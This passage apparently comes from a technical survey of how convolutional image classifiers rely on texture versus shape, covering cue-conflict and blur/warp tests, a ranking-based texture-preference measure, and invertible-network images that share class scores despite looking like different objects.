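For example, if J falls from 2 to 1, the damage is 0.5. They blurred images to weaken texture and warped them to disrupt shape. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which again suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

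But Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with warping, which could explain part of the reversal. In their example settings, which they had not matched for damage, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy from blurring. Blurring also weakens edges, so it doesn't test texture alone.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both the conflicting images and the formula for shape bias. People often disagreed about which textures the images contained. The formula gives the same shape bias, 80 per cent, to a network that recognises 80 per cent of shapes and 20 per cent of textures and to one that recognises only 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures.

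A new test uses ten categories with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures, showing each cue in isolation. The network scores 1/r on an image if the correct category is in place r in its ranking of all classes. Texture preference is the average texture score divided by the sum of the average texture and shape scores. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on images whose shape and texture conflict.

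This measures how well a network can use each cue on its own, not which cue it favors when cues conflict. Kim and colleagues judged their test partly by whether it gave the results they expected for different training methods, so its agreement with those expectations isn't independent support.

All these studies alter the input and examine the final answer, so they can't show at which layer shape information weakens, or whether the classifier ignores shape features that are still there. Testing this would require probing every layer for shape and texture.

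### Different objects with identical class scores

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) constructed images that look like one object but produce exactly the class scores of another. They used an invertible network whose output has as many numbers as its input. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the class scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network backwards.

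A network with two pixels, a and b, can illustrate the method. Let the class score be a + b and the ignored number a − b:

| Image | Pixels (a, b) | Class score | Ignored number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (4, 2) | 6 | 2 |
| Second | (1, 7) | 8 | −6 |
| Combination | (0, 6) | 6 | −6 |

The combination looks much more like the second image but has the first image's class score. On ImageNet, the combined images also looked like the pictures that supplied the ignored numbers, while all 1,000 class scores stayed the same. The network's error rate on ordinary photographs was 29.5 per cent, close to a ResNet-18's, so it wasn't an unusually poor classifier. Jacobsen and colleagues used gradient descent to produce similar images for an ordinary ResNet-152, though the scores matched only approximately.

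This failure at the output doesn't show that the hidden layers have lost the object, and in an invertible network they can't have. In the experiments with handwritten digits, a new classifier trained on the numbers that the original classifier ignored recognised the digits better than the original. Metamers matched at a hidden layer are therefore better evidence about that layer than images matched only at the output.

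Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem partly to the standard training objective, which rewards correct labels but does not require a network to use every feature that identifies an object. They demonstrated this by adding a single pixel to images of digits, whose position revealed the correct label. A ResNet trained on these images made no errors when the pixel was present, but misclassified 74 per cent of the digits without it. The invertible network misclassified 57 per cent without the pixel. This fell to 35 per cent when the researchers added terms to the training objective designed to reduce the information about the label left in the ignored numbers.
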